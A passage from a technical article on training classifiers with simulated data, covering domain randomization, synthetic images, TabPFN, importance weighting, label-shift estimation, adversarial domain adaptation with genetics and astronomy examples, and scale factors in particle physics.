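2. Set a range for each parameter. The camera could be anywhere in a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres around its approximate real position, and there could be up to ten irrelevant objects. Every surface got a flat colour, a gradient or a checker pattern, never a realistic material.
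3. For each training image, draw a random value for every parameter and a random position for the object.
4. Render the scene and store the object's position as the label.
5. Train the network on these images and use it on real ones without further training.

On 480 real webcam images, the networks were off by about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. A robot using them picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

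The group also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Accuracy dropped considerably when the training images used fewer than 1,000 different textures. Removing irrelevant objects from the training images raised the average error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Fixing the camera position raised the error on uncluttered tables from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres. Leaving out image noise made almost no difference.

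The simulation was more realistic than its garish textures suggest. The simulated objects had the size and shape of the real ones, the table had a fixed height, and the group had placed the simulated camera roughly where the real one stood. The method kept the relevant geometry accurate while randomizing details that didn't affect the answer. It succeeded at locating objects, but this doesn't show how well the approach works when a classifier has to tell similar things apart.

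*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) states the assumption formally. Suppose an image o(r, e) depends on relevant properties r, such as the object's position, and on irrelevant properties e, such as its texture, and that the two are independent. Domain randomization then trains a network f to minimise its average loss over both:

L(f) = E_e E_r E_{y|r,e} [ℓ(f(o(r, e)), y)]

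Here ℓ is the loss on one image and y is its label. If y does not depend on e, minimising this average tends to make the network's output insensitive to e. This can fail if the real value of e lies outside the chosen range, because the network has not been trained on it, or if the range is so wide that the effects of an irrelevant property begin to resemble those of a relevant one.

The pump detector illustrates the second problem. Suppose that all pumps in the plant run at the same speed, that intact ones hum at 100 hertz and cracked ones at 104, and that pitch is the only clue in the recording. The simulator produces equal numbers of each and varies the running speed, which shifts the pitch in proportion. If the speed varies by 1% either way, intact pumps hum at 99 to 101 hertz and cracked ones at about 103 to 105, so a classifier can separate them perfectly. If it varies by 10%, intact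 pumps cover 90 to 110 hertz and cracked ones 93.6 to 114.4. A hum of 104 hertz could then come from a cracked pump at normal speed or an intact one running fast, and the ideal classifier gives a 49% probability of a crack. It gives the same probability at 100 hertz. Both ranges include the plant's actual running speed, but training on the wider one makes the detector useless there.

The general formula shows when this happens. With randomized settings, the ideal classifier computes

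f(x) = Σ_e p(e|x) p(y=1|x, e)

A classifier trained across many simulator settings learns to average the answers for each setting e, weighted by p(e|x), the probability of that setting given the input x. Training on a wide range of settings reduces the best achievable accuracy when the input does not reveal the setting and the right answer depends on it. If a second sensor recorded the pump's speed, p(e|x) would concentrate on the true speed and the wide range would not reduce the best achievable accuracy, though the network would need more data and capacity to learn all the cases.

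Later robotics researchers tried to choose the ranges less arbitrarily. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes two such methods. One repeatedly adjusts the distribution of simulator settings until a robot's behaviour in simulation matches its behaviour in reality. The other, Automatic Domain Randomization, makes the simulated environments harder in stages. The first method uses real data, so it no longer relies on simulation alone.

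A more basic objection is that nobody can list everything a simulator omits. A developer can only randomize parameters that exist in the simulator, and if Tobin's group had not thought to include irrelevant objects, their error on cluttered tables would have been four times as large. But a complete list may be unnecessary. None of the group's simulated surfaces looked like a real table or robot, so the real images were strictly outside the training distribution, yet the network still worked, apparently because enough variation in texture had taught it to rely on shape. Success of this kind depends on how networks behave on inputs the simulator never produced, and no choice of parameter ranges can guarantee that behavior.

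### What the network contributes

For classification, *Towards Sim-to-Real Industrial Parts Classification with Synthetic Dataset* (Zhu, Bilal and colleagues, 2023) introduces SIP-17, a dataset of simulated images of 17 industrial parts from six use cases. Some parts are assembled and some are separate, and several are very similar in shape and surface colour. Every image comes with and without random backgrounds and post-processing, so that researchers can measure the effect of this randomization. Zhu and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the simulated images alone and tested them on real ones.

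The sim-to-real gap depends on the network as well as the simulator. For *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, a dissertation at the German Aerospace Center, Rüter (2026) trained more than 1,700 model variations on images from game engines and tested them on real images. The tasks included finding the funnel-shaped drogue at the end of a tanker aircraft's refuelling hose, labelling the ground in pictures from low-flying aircraft, and interpreting images from a driving dataset. Models differed significantly in how well they carried over to real images, and much depended on the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into features. A developer may therefore be able to reduce the gap without changing the simulator.

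Rüter also tested image augmentation, a simple form of domain randomization that alters finished training images at random and needs no access to the renderer. Colour changes were particularly helpful, which suggests that colour differences account for a good part of the gap. But in tests on spacecraft images, augmentation helped only with the kind of difference it imitated.

In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), adding less than 10% real images to a training set made up entirely of game-engine images halved the classification error. A simulator would have to improve a good deal to match the benefit of collecting a small labelled real sample.

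### Generators that learned from real images

Developers increasingly replace renderers with text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. These models are themselves trained on real images, which raises the question of why one shouldn't train the classifier directly on those images, if they still exist.

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compared training on generated images with training on real images from the generator's own training data. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images from the web. For each of five classification tasks, the researchers prompted the generator for pictures of the classes and searched LAION-2B for real ones. They then fine-tuned CLIP, an image model already trained on LAION-2B, on each set separately.

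The retrieved real images did at least as well as the generated ones in every comparison, and the difference was largest for classifying types of aircraft. On that task, CLIP's features gave an accuracy of 64.9% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, while the same number of retrieved images raised it to 82.7%. It took 500,000 generated images to match the accuracy from just 15,000 retrieved ones. Adding generated images to the full retrieved set gave worse results than the retrieved images alone.

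They traced the deficit to two causes. Generated aircraft often had the wrong number of engines or wheels, a serious fault when such details distinguish the classes. The generator also left artifacts such as blurred edges. To separate these causes, the researchers passed real images partway through the generator, which added its artifacts but kept most of the content. On aircraft, any amount of this processing reduced accuracy, so the artifacts contributed to the deficit. Moderately processed real images were still better for training than fully generated ones, so the content errors contributed too.

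A generator that has learned only from LAION-2B can't contain more information about the world than LAION-2B does. This limit doesn't apply to a renderer or a physics code, because programmers have put in knowledge of geometry or physics that a collection of photographs may lack. Geng and colleagues also distinguish learned generators from those built by experts. They note that the original images can't be retrieved if they are private or proprietary, and suggest that generated images may be most useful for combinations that the original collection lacks.

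Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an old model, and later results are more favourable to synthetic images. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports classifiers that beat models trained on real data by up to 15% on two test sets of unusual images, one of them sketches. A full answer to Geng's group would also need to compare against real sketches retrieved from the generator's training data. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), generated images generally worked as well as real ones for training a model to answer questions about pictures. But *Retrieval-enriched zero-shot image classification in low-resource domains* (2024) found that in specialised fields with few examples, generated images tended to be near-copies of the originals or plainly wrong.

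The clearest counterexample is *SynGallery* (2026), which used catalogue photographs of paintings to render them as they would appear on a gallery wall from various angles. A recogniser trained on 12,403 of these renders scored 73.5 for average precision, against 67.2 for one trained on the same number of catalogue photographs. The renders contained no new information about the paintings, but they showed how the paintings look from the side, which the studio photographs did not. Training on real gallery photographs might have worked better still.

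### TabPFN

Hand-built generators have had their strongest success with tables, such as patient records or lists of loan applicants. For decades the default method for tables was gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and have to be trained again for each new table. TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues first published in 2023, is instead a neural network that is trained once, on artificial tables alone. Given a new table in which some rows have labels, it predicts the missing labels in a single pass without changing its weights.

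The artificial tables come from random structural causal models. In such a model, arrows link the variables, and each variable depends on noise and on the variables that point to it. For each table, the generator draws a new random graph and new random functions, then runs the model repeatedly to fill the rows. In a small example, column A might be random, column B might be the square of A plus noise, and the label might be "yes" whenever A + B exceeds some threshold. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of training tables at about 130 million and lists features that imitate real data, including nonlinear interactions, uneven noise and a mixture of numbers and categories.

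The generator specifies only kinds of relationship between these columns, which don't stand for real quantities such as blood pressure or income. *TabStruct* (2025) infers from TabPFN's performance that random causal models capture much of the structure of real tables. The network also appears to learn something about this structure. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025), which has co-authors at TabPFN's developer, trained a decoder to read causal links from the network's internal activations, and the decoder outperformed several traditional methods of finding such links.

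What the network approximates is again a posterior under the simulator, but now over whole tables:

p(y|x, D) = ∫ π(y|x) p(π|D) dπ

D is the set of labelled rows, x is an unlabelled row, and π is a process that might have produced the table. The prediction averages over all processes the generator could draw, weighted by how well each one fits D. This has the same form as the average over pump speeds. Extreme variety does little harm here because a few hundred labelled rows can rule out most of the processes that don't fit, whereas a single hum could not reveal the pump's speed.

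TabPFN's weights come entirely from training on simulated data, but every prediction relies on labelled rows from the real table. It therefore shows that simulated data can be used to train a network to learn from real data, but doesn't show that a classifier can do without labelled real rows.

The results on real tables are nevertheless impressive. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the second version of TabPFN was the first model of its kind to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks, for tables of up to 10,000 rows. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the developer, Prior Labs, on the version released in September 2026, covers tables of up to a million rows. It reports that the best variant of that version ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real classification and regression datasets (*TabAbax*, 2026). The variant wins 96% of comparisons with the best method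 that does not use a pretrained model of this kind. It uses extra computation on each prediction, and the company keeps the details secret.

These are the developer's own figures, but there is less reason to worry that the test data was used in training. Some competing models learn from collections of real tables, as *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes, and these collections might include the test data. Training on artificial tables rules this out, which *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) counts among TabPFN's advantages. Developers can still tune a generator to a benchmark indirectly, by extending it wherever their model scores badly.

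TabPFN's recent history shows both the value of such extensions and the difficulty of measuring it. In June 2026, *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 harder datasets. Pretrained table models did well on tables with up to 100,000 training rows but did worse than tuned conventional methods on larger tables and on grouped data, where the test rows come from a group absent from training, such as a new hospital. For version 3.5 of TabPFN, Prior Labs changed the generator to produce more realistic grouped tables, tables with many columns, and columns with many categories. The new version improved on its predecessor in every part of BeyondArena, but the generator may not be the only reason, because the new version also has about four times as many parameters and a new way of encoding each cell. *TabICLv2*, which presents a competing model, likewise attributes that model's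 performance to a more diverse generator, a new architecture and a new training procedure.

Tests by other researchers had more mixed results, at least for the previous version. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), TabPFN-3 was level with or slightly ahead of the boosted-tree program XGBoost on most of eight medical datasets, scoring 0.842 against 0.828 on diabetes data, for example. It was behind on two intensive-care datasets, scoring 0.792 against 0.819 on MIMIC and 0.759 against 0.792 on eICU.

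Version 3.5 has not removed the weakness on grouped data either. Tuned conventional neural networks still score highest on the grouped, time-ordered and large datasets in BeyondArena. Prior Labs notes that the time-ordered datasets also tend to be large, and that its model matches these networks on grouped and time-ordered tables of up to 100,000 rows. For grouped data, the Prior Labs evaluation gave the TabPFN models the group identifiers and departed slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure. A better generator can only partly address the difficulty of a new hospital, because the labelled rows that TabPFN relies on then come from other hospitals.

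## The case for adapting to unlabelled real data

Most users of a simulator-trained classifier have real data that nobody has labelled, much as a new hospital has unlabelled patient records. The pump plant has years of recordings, and geneticists have many thousands of sequenced genomes but no record of which mutations natural selection favoured. Supporters of adaptation want to use such inputs in training, because they show how the real world differs from the simulator. Mo and Siepel (2023) make this case for genetics in *Domain-adaptive neural networks improve supervised machine learning*. They argue that researchers can vary a simulator's settings but usually cannot ensure that the ranges are wide enough.

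Unlabelled recordings show p(x), how often each kind of input occurs, but a classifier needs p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Unlabelled recordings can't show that a simulator has swapped the rattle and the hum, so every adaptation method has to assume something about how source and target are related. Lipton, Wang and Smola point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) that the task is impossible without such an assumption, and formal impossibility results state this more precisely. Three common methods each make a different assumption.

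### Weighting simulated cases

Weighting assumes covariate shift, under which the average loss on real data equals a weighted average over simulated data:

E_target[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_source[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], with w(x) = p_target(x)/p_source(x)

This follows from writing the left side as a sum of p_target(x) p(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y) over all x and y, then multiplying and dividing each term by p_source(x). The weight w(x) is the density ratio p_target(x)/p_source(x). The derivation is valid only if p(y|x) is the same in both distributions and the simulator produces every input that occurs in the plant. Shimodaira proposed training with these weights in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

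For example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 simulated pumps run slow and 100 run fast, while 90% of the plant's pumps run fast. Each slow recording gets a weight of 1/9 and each fast one a weight of 9. Suppose also that fast pumps are louder and the classifier can only apply a single loudness threshold. Without weights, training sets the threshold to suit slow pumps, and the classifier raises false alarms on fast ones. Weighting raises the threshold to suit the fast pumps that make up most of the plant.

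A classifier flexible enough to use a different threshold at each speed wouldn't need the weights. Tian (2024), crediting Shimodaira, explains in *Lecture 3* that the true p(y|x) minimises the expected loss at each x separately, so it's the best answer whichever inputs are common. Weighting therefore helps most when the model is too simple for the task, and may help little with a large network and plenty of simulated data.

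Weighting also makes training noisier. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 8,111, so n_eff is about 123. The 100 fast recordings carry 90% of the total weight. If the developer knows that speed is the problem, it's better to run the simulator again with 90% fast pumps, which needs no weights. Weighting is more useful when each simulation takes a lot of computation, or when the simulator has no setting for the property that differs.

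The developer also has to estimate the weights. Estimating the real and simulated densities separately and dividing them is error-prone, because densities are hard to estimate for recordings with many dimensions, and a small error in a small denominator produces a large error in the weight. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, call this approach naive and estimate the ratio directly. Another direct method trains a second classifier to tell simulated cases from real ones. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives a probability d(x) that a case is real, the weight is d(x)/(1 − d(x)).

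This route works best when the second classifier separates the two datasets poorly, as with the broadly similar jets from Herwig and Pythia. It would work badly for the simulated sequence alignments that Trost's group could easily tell from real ones, because with so little overlap, most simulated cases get weights near zero and a few get very large ones. Astronomers who classify supernovae have reduced this problem by grouping cases with similar ratios instead of weighting each one.

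### Estimating the class frequencies

Under label shift, the developer can correct the classifier with one number per class, w(y) = p_target(y)/p_source(y). If nobody knows how often real pumps crack, the developer can estimate that rate from the classifier's alarms.

Let s be the classifier's sensitivity, e its false-positive rate and q the unknown share of cracked pumps in the plant. Because cracked and sound pumps look the same in both places, s and e are also the same, and the developer can measure them on simulated data. The share of plant recordings that raise an alarm is then

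r = s·q + e·(1 − q), and therefore q = (r − e)/(s − e)

The pump detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose it raises an alarm on 1.089% of the plant's recordings. The formula then gives an estimate of (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89, or one cracked pump in 1,000. Treating every alarm as a crack would give about one in 92.

Lipton and colleagues give the general version for any number of classes:

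w = C⁻¹ μ

The confusion matrix C gives how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs on simulated data, and μ gives how often the classifier predicts each class on real data. For a simulator with equal numbers of cracked and sound pumps, the alarm row of C is (0.45, 0.005) and the no-alarm row is (0.05, 0.495). With μ = (0.01089, 0.98911), the weights are 0.002 for cracked pumps and 1.998 for sound ones. The developer can use them to rescale the classifier's outputs or to retrain it on weighted cases.

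The method requires that each class look the same in the source and the target, that every target class also occur in the source, and that the matrix be invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever s differs from e. The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but the estimate gets noisier as s and e get closer. Lipton and colleagues also prove an error bound that contains the term ‖w‖²/n, where n is the number of source cases, so large weights are a problem here too because they increase the bound.

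The method works much better for common classes than for rare ones. If 5% of pumps have cracks, 10,000 independent recordings give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.26 percentage points. If only 0.1% have cracks, the standard error is about 0.12 points, which is larger than the rate itself. More recordings would reduce the standard error but wouldn't correct an error in the simulator. For example, if undamaged pumps set off the alarm 1.1% of the time in reality but 1% in simulation, the estimate would rise from 5% to only 5.1% in the first case, but would more than double in the second, from 0.1% to 0.21%.

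*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with an older one by Saerens and colleagues, which uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its decisions. It starts from a guess at the class frequencies, rescales every output on the real data to fit that guess, averages the rescaled outputs to get new frequencies, and repeats until they stop changing. For two classes and m real recordings, one round is

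q_new = (1/m) Σ_i [q f(x_i)/p] / [q f(x_i)/p + (1 − q)(1 − f(x_i))/(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of cracked pumps in the simulator and q is the current estimate for the plant. With p at 50% and q at 20%, an output of 0.9 is corrected to 0.69. The method assumes the outputs are true probabilities under the simulator, so unlike the confusion matrix method, it depends on calibration.

Unlabelled data offer a partial check on the label-shift assumption. If it holds, the formula for q should give the same estimate at every threshold, apart from noise. Estimates of 1% at one threshold and 6% at another would show that at least one class looks different in the plant. Agreement across thresholds is weaker evidence, because a simulator can be wrong in ways that leave the scores consistent with some mixture of its two classes.

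### Learning features that hide the domain

Neither correction helps much when real pumps sound different from simulated ones, for instance because the plant's recordings contain a background hum that the simulator lacks. A third method trains the network to ignore such differences. Ganin and Lempitsky introduced the best-known version in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014).

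The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns each recording into a list of numbers, a label predictor uses those numbers to predict whether the pump has a crack, and a domain classifier uses the same numbers to predict whether the recording is simulated or real. The label predictor trains only on simulated recordings, because only those have crack labels. The domain classifier trains on both kinds and needs no crack labels.

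Between the feature extractor and the domain classifier is a gradient reversal layer, defined by two equations that no ordinary function could satisfy together:

R(z) = z when data pass forward, and dR/dz = −λI when gradients pass back

Here z is the list of features and I the identity matrix. Gradients tell each part of a network how to change in order to reduce the loss. The domain classifier receives the ordinary gradient and gets better at telling the domains apart. The feature extractor receives the same gradient with its sign reversed, so it changes in whatever way makes the domain classifier worse. With L_y for the label loss, L_d for the domain loss and μ for the step size, the feature extractor's parameters θ follow

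θ ← θ − μ (∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_d/∂θ)

In the plant, the domain classifier would first learn to tell the two domains apart by the background hum, and the reversed gradient would then push the hum out of the features. The label loss keeps the rattle in, because the label predictor relies on it. According to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), this training produces features that are useful for predicting the label and the same in both domains. The setting λ controls how much weight is given to making the features the same.

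The method has a theoretical motivation in a result by Ben-David and colleagues, which Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) restate in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Apart from a term for the limited number of samples, it has the form

target error ≤ source error + distance between the two input distributions + J

J is the smallest combined error on source (simulated) and target (real) data that any single classifier of the chosen type can achieve. A developer can measure the source error with simulated labels and use unlabelled data to estimate the distance between source and target. The gradient reversal network is trained to reduce both. The developer can't measure J, because it depends on the real labels. The method assumes that J is small and stays small as training changes the features.

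### Mo and Siepel's test on genetic data

Genetics suits this method because simulated genomes are easy to produce and real ones have no labels. Mo and Siepel added a gradient reversal layer to two existing networks, SIA and ReLERNN. SIA's classification task is to distinguish neutral mutations from selective sweeps, in which a beneficial mutation spreads through a population and carries the neighbouring DNA with it. SIA also estimates the selection coefficient, which measures how strongly selection favoured the mutation. ReLERNN estimates the recombination rate, which is how often chromosomes exchange segments.

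The "real" data in the main experiments were also simulated, by a more complex process than the training data, so Mo and Siepel had true answers to test against. They made the training simulator wrong in two ways. In one experiment, it lacked background selection, in which the removal of harmful mutations also removes variation near them. The "real" sequences had a gene in the middle where this happened.

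In the other experiment, the training simulator had the wrong population history. For SIA, the researchers imitated what a geneticist would do. They simulated three populations that exchanged migrants, used a standard program to fit a simpler history to the resulting sequences, and generated the training data from that fitted history. The fitted history placed the split between two of the populations much too late. For ReLERNN, they used a published history of European populations as the truth and trained on simulations of a population of constant size.

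SIA had a further difficulty because its input is a family tree of the sampled sequences. A simulator records the true tree, but researchers have to infer the tree for real sequences. The unadapted network was therefore trained on true trees and then applied to inferred ones.

In both experiments, the adapted version of SIA was clearly better than the unadapted one at finding sweeps and estimating selection coefficients. It nearly matched a network trained on labelled "real" data, which is the best one could hope for. The improvement was largest for selection coefficients, which the unadapted network estimated especially badly.

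The results for ReLERNN include a control in which the simulator was correct. The table gives the mean absolute error in the recombination rate, in units of 10⁻⁹ per DNA letter per generation. The true rates averaged about 31 in these units.

| Training simulator | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks background selection | 5.60 | 4.41 |
| Wrong population history | 8.06 | 5.45 |
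| Correct, constant population | 4.05 | 4.13 |
| Correct, European history | 4.28 | 3.93 |

Adaptation reduced the error by 21% and 32% where the simulator was wrong, and increased it by at most 2% where the simulator was right. In the last row, it reduced the error by 8% although there was no mismatch to correct, so differences of that size may just reflect variation between training runs. The reductions in the first two rows are much larger.

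Mo and Siepel then looked for conditions under which adaptation fails. They gave the "real" population a bottleneck that the training simulator lacked, meaning a period of small population size. Even when the population fell to 5% of its normal size, the adapted SIA was still better than the unadapted one. When they also added background selection and an eightfold error in the recombination rate, the adapted SIA could hardly detect sweeps. They recommend starting from the best available simulator, then using adaptation to improve on it.

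Adaptation also failed to extend the range of values the network could estimate. A network trained on simulations with selection coefficients between 0.01 and 0.02 could not estimate lower values, even when the unlabelled data contained such cases. Unlabelled data can give the network examples of unfamiliar genomes, but it does not include their selection coefficients.

The researchers also applied the adapted SIA to real data, from 12 sites in the genomes of people of European ancestry. The adapted and earlier versions both classified the same seven sites as sweeps and the other five as not, but the adapted version was more confident about the sweeps. Its estimate for the well-studied lactase gene barely changed, from 0.010 to 0.0097, while most other estimates changed by a factor of two or three. Nobody knows the true values, so the changes could be improvements or new errors. The evidence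 that adaptation helps comes from simulated "real" data, where the researchers decided how the two distributions would differ.

### Different class frequencies

The most serious problem with hiding the domain arises when the classes occur at different rates in the simulated and real data. Zhao and colleagues prove that matching the feature distributions then forces the classifier to make errors.

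Suppose that half of the simulated pumps have cracks, compared with 10% of those in the plant, and that training makes the two feature distributions identical. The label predictor's only input is the features, so it flags the same share r of recordings in both places. Its error rate is at least the difference between the share it flags and the share that are actually cracked, which is |0.5 − r| on simulated data and |r − 0.1| in the plant. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 40% for any r.

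Training pushes the error on simulated recordings towards zero, so the classifier flags half of them, and once the feature distributions match, it flags half of the plant recordings too. Out of 1,000 plant recordings, it flags 500, although only 100 come from cracked pumps, so at least 400 of the alarms are false. This happens even if cracked and sound pumps are easy to tell apart and an unadapted classifier would have made no mistakes, because the feature extractor can only match the distributions by giving many sound plant pumps the features of cracked simulated ones.

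Zhao and colleagues extend the result to imperfect matching. When the class frequencies differ, better matching raises the minimum combined error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match features while minimising the source error are "fundamentally flawed" in this situation.

Mo and Siepel's results are milder than this suggests. Their simulated training data were half sweeps, and the adapted SIA still beat the unadapted one when sweeps made up 20% or 80% of the unlabelled data. A network with perfect matching and no error on simulated data would have misclassified at least 30% of such unlabelled data, so either the matching was far from perfect or the unadapted network was even worse. When the unlabelled data consisted entirely of sweeps, the adapted network did worse than the unadapted one. For the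 human genomes, Mo and Siepel sampled about a million sites at random, and sweeps probably make up far less than 20% of those. The most important application may therefore lie outside the range in which they showed a benefit.

Equal class frequencies don't guarantee success either. In a second example by Zhao and colleagues, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5, while target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. Half of each set is positive, and a classifier that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no errors. If the feature extractor adds 1 to the source inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs, both sets cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly, so they match perfectly. But positives now lie in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any classifier that is right about a source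 case is therefore wrong about the target case with the same feature value, so its two error rates always add up to 100%.

*DIRL* (2020), which applies adaptation to simulated and real images, treats such swapped classes and unequal class frequencies as the two main limits of matching whole distributions. Mo and Siepel illustrate adaptation with a network that learns from handwritten digits and then reads photographed house numbers, but Zhao and colleagues report that gradient reversal failed in practice on that pair.

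One reply is to correct the class frequencies before matching. In the pump example, the developer would give each cracked simulated pump a weight of 0.2 and each uncracked one a weight of 1.8. Cracked pumps would then make up 10% of the simulated data, as they do in the real data, and perfect matching would no longer force any errors. But the weights are hard to find. The confusion matrix method assumes that sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same on simulated and real data, and if that were already true, matching would be less necessary.

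Another reply is to match the features separately within each class, so that cracked real pumps resemble cracked simulated ones and sound pumps resemble sound ones. The condition known as generalized label shift requires exactly this:

p_source(z|y) = p_target(z|y)

This assumption is weaker than ordinary label shift because it applies to the learned features z, not to the raw recordings. If it holds, the confusion matrix method works on the features, so a developer can alternate between estimating the class frequencies and improving the match. But matching within classes requires labels for the real cases, and developers who lack them commonly use the classifier's own predictions. If these are mostly right, the procedure can improve them. If the classifier has swapped the classes, the procedure will match cracked pumps to sound ones without revealing the error. A few labelled real recordings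 would be enough to detect a complete swap.

### Studies that estimate quantities

Some of the most careful recent tests of adaptation come from scientific studies that estimate quantities, such as an infection rate or the mass of a group of galaxies, instead of classifying. They are relevant here because they use similar networks and the same kinds of matching, but their results may not carry over directly to classifiers. Ntampaka, Ćiprijanović and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Adaptable*, consider adaptation inherently harder for quantities than for classes.

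Jang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Preserving Domain Transfer with Unlabeled Data in Misspecified Simulation-Based Inference*, try to stop matching from destroying the information that the estimate depends on. They train one network to make simulated observations look real and another to make real observations look simulated. Each simulated observation passes through both networks and keeps its original label, and training penalises the networks if that label has become harder to infer. A real observation passes through only the second network and then an estimator for simulated data.

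They compared this with two methods that match whole distributions. One was adversarial, as in gradient reversal, and the other reduced the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two samples. Two of the four tests used artificial "real" data, and the other two used measurements from a small wind tunnel and a light tunnel. The table gives the root mean squared error, which can be compared only within a row.

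| Test | No adaptation | Mean discrepancy | Adversarial | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic with delayed weekend reports | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Pendulum with unmodelled friction | 0.774 | 0.514 | 0.572 | 0.287 |
| Wind tunnel | 7.77 | 4.11 | 4.35 | 4.10 |
| Light tunnel | 66.2 | 57.5 | 47.6 | 35.3 |

The physical tests are better evidence for adaptation than Mo and Siepel's main experiments, because nobody programmed the difference between simulator and reality. In the wind tunnel, even ordinary matching nearly halved the error. The new method was no more accurate, but it assigned a much higher probability to the true value. In the epidemic test, where the simulator was almost right, no method changed the error much.

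O'Callaghan and colleagues found less benefit from matching. They tested the mean-discrepancy method on four tasks, and it was overconfident on all of them: its stated ranges contained the true value too rarely. Their own method instead adds a random error to the simulator's output and learns the size and shape of that error from the unlabelled observations. It was much better calibrated on most of the tasks. They acknowledge that it depends on choosing a suitable family of errors, and that without labels every method is limited by its assumptions about the mismatch.

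The galaxy study shows how matching can appear to succeed while the estimates remain wrong. Ntampaka and colleagues wanted to estimate the masses of galaxy clusters from the X-rays their hot gas emits. They trained networks on 1,041 clusters from the cosmological simulation Magneticum and tested them on 329 clusters from another, IllustrisTNG, most of them seen from three directions. IllustrisTNG stood in for the real universe. It models the effect of black holes on the gas differently, and the researchers also simulated its observations with a more realistic telescope and noise.

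An ordinary network had a typical error of 6.1% on held-out Magneticum clusters and 7.5% on IllustrisTNG, where it also underestimated masses by about 5%. A second network, trained on clusters with deliberately varied gas masses and temperatures (a form of domain randomization), did no better. A third also learned to reconstruct the inputs of unlabelled IllustrisTNG clusters from the features it used to estimate mass. In a plot of those features, the Magneticum and IllustrisTNG clusters occupied nearly the same regions. The third network's typical error was almost the same on both simulations, at 7.7% and 7.6%, so its error on held-out Magneticum clusters was a good estimate of the scatter on IllustrisTNG. But it underestimated the IllustrisTNG masses by about 7%, the largest bias of the three.

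A simple formula based on gas mass times temperature had an error of only 5.4% on IllustrisTNG. The comparison favours the formula, because the researchers had fitted it to the true IllustrisTNG masses, which were not used to train the networks. Still, the result shows that the inputs contained enough information for a better estimate. The third network's bias could not be detected from unlabelled clusters, however well their features matched. Astronomers could remove it with weak lensing, which measures a cluster's mass from how its gravity distorts images of the galaxies behind it. The individual measurements are noisy but have relatively little bias, so they can serve as imperfect labels for real clusters.

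## The case for learning and calibrating on real data

Supporters of the third view want to use real data to train a classifier, or at least to decide how far to trust it, even if the labels are imperfect, such as masses from weak lensing. The simplest version adds a few labelled real cases to the simulated ones. Astronomers have done this, and so have AI developers with activation probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input.

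Particle physicists have taken this view furthest, although nobody can look up the true class of a single real jet. They can use criteria unrelated to the classifier to select groups of real jets that almost all belong to one class, then measure how well the classifier does on them. They can also train a classifier without labeling individual jets, using two groups of real jets that contain the classes in different proportions.

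### Scale factors

Suppose technicians at the pump plant open some pumps for routine maintenance and find 200 with cracked bearings. If the detector had flagged 160 of those pumps, its real sensitivity is about 80%, whatever it was in simulation. This estimate holds only if the technicians' reason for opening a pump has nothing to do with the detector. If they opened only the pumps it had flagged, the measured sensitivity would be 100%, because every crack they found would be one the detector had caught.

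Physicists divide the real rate by the simulated one:

scale factor = ε_data / ε_sim

Here ε is the share of jets of a given class that the classifier tags. Greif (2026), in *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section*, calls scale factors the "gold standard" for measuring uncertainty in jet classification. Nearly every analysis that uses jet classifiers applies them, at both ATLAS and CMS, the collider's other large general-purpose experiment.

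ATLAS physicists find real bottom jets without the classifier by looking for pairs of top quarks. A top quark nearly always decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W boson sometimes produces an electron or a muon. A collision with exactly one electron, one muon of opposite charge and two jets is therefore probably a top pair, and its two jets probably contain bottom quarks. They make this more certain by checking that the combined mass of each jet and its electron or muon fits the decay of a top quark.

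Some other jets still get in, and their contribution has to come off. If r is the share of selected real jets that the classifier tags, π the share that really are bottom jets and ε_other the tagging rate for the rest, then

ε_data = [r − (1 − π) ε_other] / π

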